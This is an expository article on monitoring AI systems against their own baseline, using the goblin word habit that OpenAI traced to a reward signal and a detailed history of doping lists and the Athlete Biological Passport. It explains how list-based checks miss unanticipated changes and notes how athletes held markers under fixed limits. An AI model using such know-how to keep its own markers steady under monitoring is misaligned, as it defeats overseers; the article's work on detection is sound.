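# Monitoring AI systems against their own baseline for capabilities and behaviours that no list anticipates

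## What a list checks and what a baseline checks

Monitoring an AI system against its own baseline means measuring it repeatedly and comparing each new measurement with earlier ones, in the hope of noticing changes that nobody thought to look for. Most safety tests instead check for one particular danger, such as help with making a weapon. Anti-doping authorities use both methods. They test athletes for a list of banned substances and keep a record of each athlete's blood values, called the Athlete Biological Passport. AI developers and regulators have mostly relied on lists.

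OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety document for a November 2025 release, gives a small example of a change that a list could not catch. It reports scores in thirteen categories of unwanted output, including extremism, harassment and emotional reliance. Each score is the share of difficult test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. OpenAI gave no pass mark. It judged both new models comparable to their predecessors but reported some light regressions. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.747 on harassment, down from 0.815 for the earlier model.

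After the launch, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. None of the thirteen test categories covered word choice, so none of the scores, good or weak, measured this change. The habit was harmless, but the tests would also have missed a harmful one that fell outside their categories.

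### The terms

The thirteen categories are a list-based check, meaning a test or prohibition that covers only items that somebody named in advance. Because the items are named, a bad result means something fairly definite. If a model's score on self-harm instructions drops, its developer knows roughly what has gone wrong. But naming the items also limits the check. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that because people write the tests, the tests can cover only risks that people have already conceived and learned to measure. A test can also become saturated, which means the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI built the test set behind its thirteen scores because models had come close to the top on its older one.

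How much a longer list would help depends on why something is missing from it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes risks that AI testers have overlooked but specialists in another field have documented from behaviours that arise from complex combinations of factors without any prior indication. Wider reading can add the overlooked risks to a list. Comparison with a baseline might help with the other behaviours, which can't be listed in advance.

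A profile is a set of measurements of one system, or one athlete, taken over time. Each quantity measured is a marker, which an observer tracks because it responds to what they want to detect. The baseline is the earlier measurements, or a prediction made from them, with which the observer compares a new measurement. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) uses "baseline" more loosely, for anything against which current behaviour is judged, including the model's training data.

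An anomaly is a measurement or pattern that would be unlikely if nothing had changed. Drift is a lasting change away from the baseline, sudden or gradual, whatever its cause. One anomaly does not establish drift, because language models give varying answers to the same request. An agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) varies more, since each step shapes the next. Testers therefore need to know how much a system varies when nothing has changed before they can call a result unlikely. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a preliminary measurement of this variation. The tester runs the system many times on the same task, with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed, and records how much the runs differ.

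### Capability and behaviour

A profile can record a system's capabilities and its behaviour. Capabilities are what the system can do when it is well prompted and tries. Behaviour is what it does in given circumstances, whatever else it could do. Researchers often call a systematic tendency in behaviour a "propensity".

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that separates a model's abilities from its tendencies. The model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. The researchers used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme of four such tendencies, on questions easy enough that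 ability was not the obstacle, and measured the resulting shift. Because such a prompt changes what the model chooses without retraining it, the model's behaviour changes while its underlying capability stays the same.

If a new model gains an ability that none of its users ask for, a record of everyday use will look the same as before. Someone has to prompt for the ability deliberately to find it.

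The difference affects how one reads a score. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's capability, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. More capability always helps. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty with an ideal band that runs from b₁ to b₂:

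P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. In the full version, the curve also gets steeper when the band is narrow. Success now falls off on both sides. A monitor that flags only drops in a score may therefore suit capability but miss a tendency that moves within the band, or one that moves out of the band on some tasks and into it on others. A decline in overall accuracy could come from lost ability or from a shifted tendency.

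Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capabilities and tendencies together than from either alone, but the gain depends on the task. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the gain appeared for the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on tests where half of the questions had no answer in the text provided. They have since published material for measuring 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to need for power, and observe that only some of these matter on any given task.

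### Three kinds of baseline

The most direct comparison is with the system's own past. Medical data show why this can be worth the trouble. Laboratories usually judge a blood count against a general range for healthy adults, which for white cells is 4.5 to 11 thousand per microlitre. In *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023) followed healthy adults' counts over twenty years and found that values within one person varied only 30–70% as much as values between people. If someone's white cell count rose from its usual 5 thousand to 9 thousand, it would still be inside the general range, and only that person's own record would show the rise.

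Comparing a person or an AI system with their own past requires enough earlier measurements. *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* describes two ways of setting personal limits for a blood test. The fully personal one typically needs at least five samples. The other needs fewer because it uses the average variation within a person from the wider population, but it assumes that everyone varies by about the same amount. AI developers also have few earlier measurements to use when they replace a model after a few months. Unlike doctors, they can keep a frozen copy of the system as its testers approved it, and Richard and colleagues describe periodically feeding that copy a sample of live inputs to see whether the system in service now responds differently.

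A population of similar systems can serve as the baseline when a system has no history, or when the fault may have been there from the start. A trait present at the first measurement never appears as a change, but it may still stand out against other developers' models. As with the blood counts, though, a wide population range hides shifts in an individual system. A population also doesn't help if all its members share the fault.

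The third possible baseline is a forecast of where the system should be by now. In some of their analyses, Foy and colleagues first subtracted the slow change in blood counts that comes with age, so that ordinary ageing would not count as a departure. AI models need a similar adjustment because developers expect each release to do better than the last. Nearly every new model would look anomalous compared with its own past, but comparison with a forecast would flag only those that improved much faster or much more slowly than expected.

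*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) uses a simulation to compare a check of this general type with a list-based one. Artificial decision-makers chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited actions, and the other compared the distribution of all actions with the expected distribution. With false alarms limited to at most 5% of clean runs for both, the first monitor gave a median warning of 12 steps before the violation became observable, and the second gave 65. The simulation was designed so that the harmless actions shifted first and the prohibited one rose only later. The result therefore supports the claim that a baseline gives earlier warning when harmless actions shift first, but it isn't evidence that they do so in real systems.

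### Three sources of drift

When a marker moves and stays moved, the obvious explanation is that the system itself changed. This happened with the goblins, which OpenAI traced to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal had favoured answers with creature metaphors, and the habit then spread to answers outside that personality. A system can change without a new version. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same, and agents can change through their stored memory, prompts or tools while the underlying model stays the same.

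The inputs or the users may have changed, rather than the model. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from breast-cancer screening in which a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images. The rate at which women were called back tripled, although the AI system reading the images had not changed. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins could have risen for a similar reason. At one stage the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. If its share of responses had doubled to 5%, total mentions would have risen by about two thirds without any change in the model. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose in both conditions, so greater use of the personality could not be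 the whole explanation.

Finally, the measuring instrument may have changed. Many AI tests use another language model as the judge. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, depends on a commercial judge that its provider can alter without notice. The paper gauges this risk from a comparable change. Altering the wording of the prompt or the format of the response moved the judge's accuracy by roughly 0.04 with OpenAI's o3, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Drift of that size could easily look like a change in the system under test.

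Rotalinti and colleagues stress that different kinds of drift can produce the same pattern of decline, so a performance figure alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Evaluators can separate them by holding parts of the comparison fixed. If a frozen copy and the current system receive the same inputs and the same judge scores both, a gap larger than normal variation points to a change in the system. The judge has changed if it gives different scores to answers it has already marked.

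### How many flags are real

A method that looks for any difference will find many that do not matter. Anthropic makes this point about its own work on model diffing, which means comparing the outputs or internal activity of two models to find how they differ. A single comparison can turn up thousands of differences in internal activity, and perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to risky behaviour.

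Three quantities determine how far one can trust a flag. Sensitivity is the share of real changes of interest that a method flags. Specificity is the share of unchanged cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common real changes of interest are among the cases examined. The share of flags that are real is then

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

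The proportion of a method's flags that are real is the number of real changes it flags divided by the total number of flags, including false alarms. In an invented example, a method with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes 1,000 comparisons, 10 of which involve a real change. It flags 9 real changes and raises about 50 false alarms, so about 15% of its flags are real. Perfect sensitivity would raise that only to about 17%, while 99% specificity, with sensitivity still at 90%, would raise it to about 48%. When real changes are rare, avoiding false alarms improves this proportion more than catching the remaining real changes does.

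The formula classifies each case as changed or unchanged, and the goblins don't fit neatly into either category because the change was real but, for most purposes, of no interest. Anyone who applies the formula to an AI system has to decide how to count such cases. A safety team that wants to hear only about dangerous changes will have to count them as false alarms, which makes a given method look considerably less specific than it would to a team that wants to hear about every change.

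Adjusting these quantities does not help detect a change that leaves every marker where it was. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's output before and after the launch, but it included the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to add it. A later search of the training data for GPT-5.5 also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Counting every word would have caught all of them, along with many meaningless fluctuations, but would still have missed a change in what the model did with its tools. With a baseline, observers don't have to name a change in advance, but they can detect it only if it affects something they measure.

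## The prohibited list in sport and the drugs it missed

Anti-doping authorities relied on lists for about four decades before they introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. Athletes found several ways around the lists, and the authorities at first responded by improving the lists and the accompanying laboratory tests.

### From the first list to the annual one

The Danish cyclist Knud Enemark Jensen crashed in a time trial at the 1960 Rome Olympics and died in hospital. According to *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies* (2026), the autopsy showed that he had taken amphetamines, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) set up a doping subcommittee two years later. The IOC published its first list of banned substances in 1967, but accounts of its contents differ. *New Trends of Doping in Sport* (Kobarfard, 2010) gives five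 groups of drugs, including stimulants, narcotic painkillers and tranquillisers, while *Genes, Gender, Hormones, and Doping in Sport* also includes alcohol and cannabis. Neither account includes anabolic steroids, the muscle-building drugs related to testosterone.

Steroids were probably already in use by then. Soviet weightlifters allegedly took testosterone in the 1950s, as Cooper, McGrath and Heather (2013) note in *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*. But according to *Genes, Gender, Hormones, and Doping in Sport*, the IOC had no way to test for steroids until 1975 and added them to the list only in 1976.

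The main laboratory method was mass spectrometry, which identifies a substance from the masses of its molecules and of the fragments they break into. Each synthetic steroid produces a distinctive pattern, which the laboratory compares with a catalogue of known patterns. The catalogue is therefore a second list, and a laboratory can report a match only for a drug that is in it.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) took over the list under a code that governments and sports bodies adopted in 2003, and it publishes a new version at least once a year. WADA can ban a substance or method that meets two of three criteria: it could improve performance, it endangers health, or it violates the spirit of sport (*The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping*). The version now in force, WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* (2025), bans six classes of substances and three classes of methods at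 all times. It bans four more classes only during competition, and beta-blockers only in particular sports. WADA has published the 2027 list, which takes effect on 1 January.

A published list has advantages. Athletes can check a medicine before they take it, and New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission urges them to do so because they are responsible for anything found in their samples, whatever they intended. Such a strict rule would be hard to defend if athletes could not find out what it covered. A positive test is also direct evidence, since the laboratory has found the substance itself. For a synthetic steroid, the laboratory does not need to know what is normal for that athlete. Cooper and colleagues report that traces can remain detectable months after the last dose.

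A positive test shows that a drug was present, but not how it got there. Cooper and colleagues describe an analysis in which 15% of 634 nutritional supplements from 13 countries contained steroids or related compounds not listed on the label. An athlete may therefore test positive after taking a drug unknowingly, though under strict responsibility the athlete still answers for the result.

### EPO, banned ten years before a test

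The kidneys release erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Doctors give a manufactured version to patients with anaemia. In endurance athletes, it delays fatigue by increasing the supply of oxygen to the muscles.

The IOC banned EPO in 1990, but laboratories could not enforce the ban. Everyone has some EPO in their body, so finding it in a sample did not prove doping. In June 2000 the French researchers Françoise Lasne and Jacques de Ceaurriz published a way to tell manufactured EPO from natural EPO. The two differ in electrical charge, so they settle at different positions in a gel under an electric field, and the resulting bands show which is present. Testers first used the method at the Olympics that September.

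For ten years, then, EPO was on the list, but athletes could use it with little fear of testing positive. The authorities knew what they were looking for, unlike OpenAI with the goblins, but had no test for it.

### Population limits and how athletes stayed within them

Without a test for the drug, authorities could still look for its effect on the blood. Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, describe the upper limits used before individual records. One limited haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that consists of red cells, to 50% for men and 47% for women.

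These limits produced errors in both directions. Dragčević and colleagues cite research in which 3.9% of men who were not athletes, and 10.4% of elite male rowers, had a natural haematocrit (red cells as a share of blood volume) above 51%. A 50% limit would flag at least one in ten clean rowers like these, which puts its specificity among them below 90%. A rower with a natural haematocrit of 42% could use EPO to raise it to 49%, an increase of a sixth, and still be within the limit. Athletes did adjust their doses to stay under the limit. A higher limit would have flagged fewer clean rowers but given those who doped more room to raise their haematocrit.

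Testosterone presented a similar problem, because the body makes it too. From 1984 the authorities compared it with epitestosterone, a related hormone that normally appears in urine in about the same quantity, so the ratio between them is usually around 1. Taking testosterone raises the ratio because it doesn't raise epitestosterone. WADA set the limit at 4, so a typical athlete could quadruple the ratio without exceeding it.

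Some athletes had much more room than that. A common genetic variant lowers the ratio considerably. In one study cited by Dragčević and colleagues, 80% of Asian athletes and 6.9% of Caucasian athletes carried two copies. A hypothetical athlete with a natural ratio of 0.2 could raise it twentyfold before reaching 4.

The Bay Area Laboratory Co-operative (BALCO), a Californian company that supplied leading athletes, avoided raising the ratio by using a skin cream known as "The Cream". It contained both testosterone and epitestosterone, so the two hormones increased together, and a stricter limit on the ratio would have made no difference. Anyone who knows how a marker is calculated may be able to hold it steady in the same way.

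The screening rules that Cooper and colleagues describe include a partial safeguard. Laboratories also follow up any sample in which either hormone exceeds 200 nanograms per millilitre. They then measure the proportions of two forms of carbon in the steroids, which differ between commercial testosterone and the body's own. This test gives much better evidence than the ratio, but under these rules laboratories run it only after a cruder measure has flagged the sample, and an athlete who used The Cream sparingly could avoid being flagged.

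WADA later responded by calculating limits for each athlete separately, though the 2026 list still sets fixed limits for certain permitted medicines. For example, an athlete may inhale the asthma drug salbutamol up to a stated dose, and more than 1,000 nanograms per millilitre in urine counts as a positive test. Athletes can clear themselves through a controlled study showing that a permitted dose produced the high reading, which in effect replaces the population limit with a measurement of their own body.

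### THG, the steroid missing from the catalogue

BALCO's other product, "The Clear", was a steroid that laboratories did not know existed. It was tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), which is gestrinone, a known hormone drug, with four added hydrogen atoms. In *Tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) is a potent androgen and progestin* (2004), Death, McGrath and colleagues note that THG also resembles trenbolone, a powerful steroid that was already banned. No company had marketed THG, so nothing had been published about its hormonal effects until they and others tested it.

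The small chemical change defeated the standard test. A urine sample contains many compounds, and in a targeted test the laboratory checks only for the masses that known drugs and their breakdown products would produce. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Intentional Doping of the Worst Sort’ Found Among U.S. Track Athletes* explained that altering a steroid's structure makes it undetectable until somebody identifies the new version independently. Making the instrument more sensitive to known steroids would not have helped, because the laboratory was not looking for THG.

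The breakthrough came on 5 June 2003, when, according to the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), an anonymous caller reported that BALCO's head, Victor Conte, was distributing an undetectable steroid. A syringe containing some of the steroid arrived the next day. The caller was a track and field coach, whom the University of Bristol's *THG* identifies as Trevor Graham. USADA sent part of the contents to Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The laboratory detected an unidentified steroid in the week of 16 June and had worked out its structure by mid-July.

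UCLA then developed a urine test for THG. The Daily Bruin's *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid* (2003) reported that the steroid was present in samples from athletes whom earlier tests had cleared. The laboratory had not known what to look for until it analysed a few drops from a syringe.

A year earlier, Catlin's team had found norbolethone, another steroid that had never been on the market, without a syringe to analyse. Researchers had given norbolethone to patients in clinical trials in the 1960s and recorded its chemical signature, so the team could compare that record with the athlete's sample. This suggests that a good laboratory can sometimes find an unexpected drug if someone has documented it. There was no such record for THG. A laboratory might eventually have noticed it anyway, but it isn't clear how long that would have taken. Cooper and colleagues point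 out that chemists could modify testosterone or progesterone, another natural hormone, to produce an almost limitless number of further steroids.

### Banning what nobody has named

WADA has tried to cover such drugs by widening the rules. The 2026 list names THG and dozens of other steroids, then adds "other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". It uses nearly the same wording for EPO and related agents. That class now includes drugs that imitate EPO and others, such as roxadustat, that cause the body to produce more of its own. A test that distinguishes manufactured EPO from natural EPO would miss the second type, because the extra EPO is natural, so laboratories have to look for the drug itself.

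Wording that also bans substances similar to those listed removes the defence that a new steroid was not on the list. Laboratories still wouldn't know what to search for, so such wording would not have made THG easier to find. It is also less clear than a list, because an athlete cannot look up a substance that is banned only for resembling a listed one, and the authority may have to argue about what counts as similar.

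The class of non-approved substances, S0, goes further by banning any drug that the rest of the list does not address and that no government health authority has approved for human treatment. Examples include designer drugs, veterinary drugs, and drugs still in development or abandoned by their makers. S0 bans these drugs by default, without WADA having to describe them as it does elsewhere on the list, so it would cover a designer steroid even if it resembled no known drug. For 2027 WADA has added peptides (short chains of amino acids) to the examples, and the Sport Integrity Commission stresses that a peptide need not be named on the list to be banned.

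However, S0 does not cover a medicine that any regulator has approved, even if it turns out to help athletes. For example, WADA's experts extensively reviewed the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Mounjaro and left them permitted for 2027, while noting that new evidence about their effects on athletes could change the decision. WADA's Monitoring Program tracks selected permitted substances for patterns of misuse. It could give early warning about an approved drug, but only if WADA has already selected that drug.

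Carbon monoxide shows that the rules still follow practice. Inhaling small amounts repeatedly may stimulate the production of red blood cells. According to *Без угарного газа и пиявок* (2026), from the Russian news agency TASS, the website Escape Collective reported during the 2024 Tour de France that three professional teams might be using it. Cycling's governing body banned it outside medical facilities in February 2025, and WADA's ban took effect in January 2026, about eighteen months after the report. WADA already broadly banned artificially improving the uptake or delivery of oxygen, but still saw a need for a specific entry.

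### Testing for an effect

Bioassays can detect a drug whose structure is unknown. Steroids act by attaching to the androgen receptor, a protein that switches on particular genes. Scientists put the receptor into yeast or mammalian cells and link it to a gene with an easily measured product, such as a fluorescent protein. If the cells glow, something in the sample has activated the receptor. A yeast version of this test confirmed that THG was a potent steroid.

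Cooper and colleagues describe a comparison on 18 dietary supplements. Mass spectrometry found steroids in 11 of them, and the bioassay was positive for those 11 and for two of the other seven. A different kind of mass spectrometry then identified a steroid in each of those two, so the first method had missed them. The sample is very small and consists of supplements, not athletes' urine, but it does show the advantage of testing for an effect.

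Weller (2012), in *A Unifying Review of Bioassay-Guided Fractionation, Effect-Directed Analysis and Related Techniques*, makes a general case for this approach as an alternative to ever longer lists of chemicals. He acknowledges that an observed effect often cannot be traced to a specific compound. The usual procedure is to separate the sample into parts, find the part that produces the effect, and identify what is in it. An anti-doping authority would need that last step, since a cell that glows when exposed to a sample is weak evidence against a particular athlete.

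Testing urine is also difficult because the athlete's own testosterone activates the androgen receptor. In one screening of 63 supplements, cited by Cooper and colleagues, only 18 showed no effect on the receptor, though some of the others blocked it instead of activating it. Some steroids are inactive until the body converts them, so a simple cell test can miss them unless the laboratory first treats the sample or uses liver cells.

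The larger limitation is that someone has to choose which effect to test for. An androgen bioassay can detect steroids that nobody has named, but not EPO, which works through a different receptor, or a drug that improves performance in a way nobody has thought to test for.

### Keeping samples for later tests

If a drug has no test today, the authorities can keep the sample until one exists. Dragčević and colleagues report that testers currently divide each sample in two. The laboratory analyses one part immediately, and the other goes into storage for up to ten years in case a new method or a disputed result calls for further analysis.

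Testing stored samples later can reveal drugs that were missed at the time. There was no official EPO test when riders gave urine samples at the 1999 Tour de France. In 2005 the French national anti-doping laboratory reported results for 84 leftover samples, which it had tested as research to validate an improved EPO method. Twenty were positive, 34 were negative, and 30 were inconclusive because the samples had degraded. Of the 54 samples that gave a clear result, 37% contained manufactured EPO.

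The laboratory had only sample numbers, but the newspaper *L'Équipe* obtained Lance Armstrong's anti-doping forms and matched six positive samples to him. The results did not lead directly to a penalty, but USADA banned Armstrong for life in 2012 after investigating his team. The World Anti-Doping Code allows authorities to punish an athlete on evidence from an investigation, without a positive sample. In 2013 the French Senate published documents that linked 13 of the 20 positive samples to six riders, including Armstrong. The other seven samples remain unidentified.

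Storing samples allowed laboratories to check them for a drug once a test existed, but about a third of the samples were no longer usable after six years. A later test also needs a specific target. If nobody had sent in the syringe, laboratories could have kept urine containing THG for a decade without knowing to re-examine it.

A stored sample also preserves only what was in the athlete's body on the day it was taken. Erik Zabel, who rode in the 1999 Tour, later admitted taking EPO in the two to three weeks before the race, but not during it. By the time he gave a sample, the drug could have left his body while the extra red blood cells remained.

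## The Athlete Biological Passport

The Athlete Biological Passport records measurements from an athlete's blood and urine over months or years. Software compares each new result with limits based partly on the athlete's earlier results, and experts review the profiles that look abnormal. According to *The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011), cycling's governing body was the first to adopt the passport, in 2008, and WADA published guidelines for other anti-doping organisations a year later. Several riders then received bans because of their blood profiles alone, without a laboratory finding a drug.

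### The blood markers

The oldest part of the passport, the blood module, aims to detect any artificial increase in the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. A laboratory measures about a dozen quantities in each sample, but the module depends mainly on two markers. One is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. The other is the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, young cells that the bone marrow has only recently released:

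OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(reticulocyte %)

The score rises after an athlete stops taking EPO. During a course of the drug, the marrow releases extra young red cells and haemoglobin gradually increases. When the athlete stops, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes less EPO of its own, so the marrow slows down. Red cells live about 120 days, so haemoglobin can stay high for weeks while young cells are scarce.

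A hypothetical athlete normally has a haemoglobin of 150 g/L and 1.0% reticulocytes, so his OFF-score is 150 − 60√1.0, or 90. Some time after a course of EPO, his haemoglobin is 165 g/L and his reticulocytes are at 0.4%, which raises the score to 165 − 60√0.4, or about 127. Higher haemoglobin accounts for 15 points of the rise and lower reticulocytes for the other 22. Both values are within the older fixed limits for men that Dragčević and colleagues list, 175 g/L for haemoglobin and 2% for reticulocytes.

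The score can fall during the course itself. With a haemoglobin of 155 and 2.0% reticulocytes, the same athlete would score about 70. An abnormally low score can therefore be as informative as a high one.

Athletes who store their own blood and reinfuse it before a race produce a similar pattern. Removing the blood makes the marrow release more young cells, and returning it makes the marrow release fewer. A urine test for EPO would not detect this because the athlete has taken no drug.

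Two other markers, the reticulocyte percentage by itself and the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, provide supporting evidence. The latter combines seven measurements. Its designers fitted it to data from doped and clean athletes, so it may work best for the kinds of doping in those data. The reasoning behind the OFF-score comes instead from how the body regulates red cells.

### Limits that adapt to the athlete

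An athlete's first sample has no earlier results to compare it with. *Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (Sottas et al., 2007) addresses this by starting from population data and giving the athlete's own results more weight as they accumulate. Sottas and colleagues developed the method for the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, and the blood module uses the same approach. The method produces adaptive limits, the bounds within which the next value is expected to fall, and the software recalculates them after each new measurement.

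The calculation separates the variation between athletes from the variation within one athlete. Let μ be the current estimate of the athlete's average, and v the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that expresses the uncertainty of that estimate. Let w be the variance of one athlete's values around their own average. If the values follow a normal distribution, 99% of an unchanged athlete's next values should fall within

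μ ± 2.58 × √(v + w)

After a new value x, the software updates the estimate and its uncertainty:

new v = 1 / (1/v + 1/w)

new μ = new v × (μ/v + x/w)

In a worked example for haemoglobin, the population average is 148 g/L. Before any samples, v is the variance between athletes, 57.15, and w, the variance within one athlete's samples, is 28.22. These give first limits of 124 and 172. If the first sample is 134, the athlete's estimated average moves about two thirds of the way towards it, to 138.6, and the limits become 121 and 156. A second sample of 142 changes them to 124 and 156. A third sample of 160 would then be above this athlete's upper limit, although it is well within the limits for the population.

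The same calculation protects athletes whose haemoglobin is naturally high. If the first sample had been 165, the next limits would have been about 142 and 177. A later reading of 174 would then have been acceptable, although it is above the population limit of 172.

As samples accumulate, v approaches zero but w stays the same, so the limits narrow but never meet. In this example they would end up about 27 g/L apart, compared with 48 at the start. Sottas and colleagues show the profile of a real rider whose limits began at 124 and 172 and narrowed to 121 and 150 over nine tests. The rider was later convicted of using CERA, a variant of manufactured EPO.

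Robinson, Sottas and colleagues (2007), in *Bayesian detection of abnormal hematological values to introduce a no-start rule*, measured how much this helps. They used a two-month trial in which 16 healthy men received EPO and 16 received a placebo or nothing. To imitate athletes avoiding the haematocrit limit, the trial's doctors halved the dose once haematocrit reached 45% and replaced the drug with salt water above 50%. The table shows how many of the 178 samples from the men on EPO fell outside the limits when the limits were set for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

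| Marker and type of limit | Flagged at 1 in 100 | Flagged at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin, population limit | 18 (10%) | 3 (2%) |
| Haemoglobin, adaptive limit | 59 (33%) | 33 (19%) |
| Abnormal Blood Profile Score, population limit | 78 (44%) | 55 (31%) |
| Abnormal Blood Profile Score, adaptive limit | 119 (67%) | 102 (57%) |

Among 1,039 samples from people who had not taken EPO, the adaptive haemoglobin limit produced 11 false alarms at the 1 in 100 setting and the population limit produced 17, so the extra detections did not come from generally looser limits. The athletes' own histories explain only part of the improvement, because the adaptive model also allowed for sex, age, ethnicity, altitude and type of sport. The figures for the combined score may somewhat overstate its performance, since the paper that introduced it had drawn on the same trial. Even with adaptive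 limits, haemoglobin alone missed two thirds of the samples from people who had taken EPO.

### From a flag to a case

The software flags a haemoglobin value or OFF-score that falls outside the athlete's 99% limits. It also examines recent values as a sequence, because a profile can swing implausibly even when no single value crosses a limit. The threshold for sequences is stricter, at 99.9%.

At a 99% threshold, about 1 in 100 samples from an unchanged athlete will trigger a flag on a given marker. This doesn't mean that a flagged athlete has a 99% chance of having doped. If doping is rare among the athletes tested, many of the flags will be false alarms. Dragčević and colleagues reproduce a scale that labels results of 99.8–99.9% "practically proved doping". If those figures are percentiles from the adaptive model, the label is too strong, because the model calculates only how rare a value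 would be without doping.

For this reason, a flag only begins an inquiry. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management* gives the initial review to an Athlete Passport Management Unit, which manages profiles for the responsible anti-doping organisation. The unit can send the profile to outside experts or recommend further tests at particular times, since a well-timed urine test may find the drug itself.

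Three experts review a flagged profile along with information about the athlete's travel, illnesses, blood donations and altitude training. If they conclude that the profile indicates doping, the authority can bring a case for the use of a prohibited substance or method without naming the drug. The athlete can offer another explanation, and the experts check it against published research.

Laboratory errors can also look like changes in the athlete. In the passport's early years, athletes often blamed abnormal results on differences in how organisations handled blood, and authorities discarded 5–8% of such samples as inadmissible. WADA now requires cool transport and the same type and model of analyser for every sample. Laboratories also calculate a blood stability score from the temperature and duration of the journey to check whether a sample has deteriorated too much to use.

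### Why a few samples are not enough

It might seem fairer to judge athletes only by their own results, without assumptions from other people. A simple test of this kind appears in Berthelot, Gelein and colleagues (2025), in *Z-scores-based methods and their application to biological monitoring*. It compares a new value with the mean and standard deviation, s, of m past values:

T = (new value − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/m))

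The term 1/m allows for uncertainty about the athlete's true average. If nothing has changed and the values are independent and normally distributed, T follows Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has wider tails than the normal one when m is small, because a few values give a poor estimate of the spread.

Suppose an athlete's past values on some marker are 62, 64, 63, 61 and 65, and the new value is 70. The past mean is 63 and s is about 1.58, so T is 7 / (1.58 × 1.095), or about 4.0. With five past values, the limit for a 1% false-alarm rate is 4.6, so the new value is not flagged, even though it is five units above the highest past value. It would have to reach about 71 to be flagged.

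If someone knew that the athlete's true standard deviation was 1.58, the limit would be 2.58 and any value above about 67.5 would trigger a flag. With shorter records, the 1% limit for T is even higher, at about 9.9 with three past values and about 64 with two, which makes the test practically useless. With ten past values it falls to about 3.2.

The adaptive model avoids most of this difficulty by taking w from population data. But an athlete who naturally varies more than other people will get false flags on more than 1% of samples, while one who varies less can dope more without being flagged. For the testosterone ratio, the model described by Sottas and colleagues reduces this problem by also updating its estimate of the athlete's own variability.

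Berthelot and colleagues applied tests based entirely on each athlete's own record to measurements from 3,936 French professional footballers, usually taken six months apart, and from 1,683 cyclists. They set the tests to flag 5% of unchanged athletes on each marker. A test for one isolated outlier flagged between 5.0% and 10.3% of athletes, depending on the marker and the sport. Among cyclists, it flagged 7.8% for haemoglobin and 7.6% for the OFF-score.

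Another test looked for a run of consecutive values at a different level from the rest. It flagged 9.8% of cyclists for haemoglobin and 13.1% for the OFF-score. The results furthest above the nominal rate were for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, and insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a hormone that responds to growth hormone. The test flagged 26.7% of cyclists and 18.7% of footballers for ferritin, and 36.0% of cyclists, about seven times the nominal rate, for IGF-1.

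Some of these flags may reflect doping, but others may reflect real changes with different causes. Training, diet, injury, infection and iron supplements can all change ferritin, and training and food intake also affect IGF-1. Other flags may have arisen because the data did not fully meet the test's assumptions. The values were not quite normally distributed even after the researchers had transformed them, and cycling samples taken only days apart may not have been independent.

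The data also contained probable errors. Between 4% and 5% of athletes with at least three measurements had identical haemoglobin values in every sample, which the researchers mention when discussing malfunctioning devices. They had no information about the devices or the athletes' illnesses and medicines, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Their results come from their own tests, not WADA's software, but they show that the rate at which real athletes trigger flags can be far from the stated false-alarm rate.

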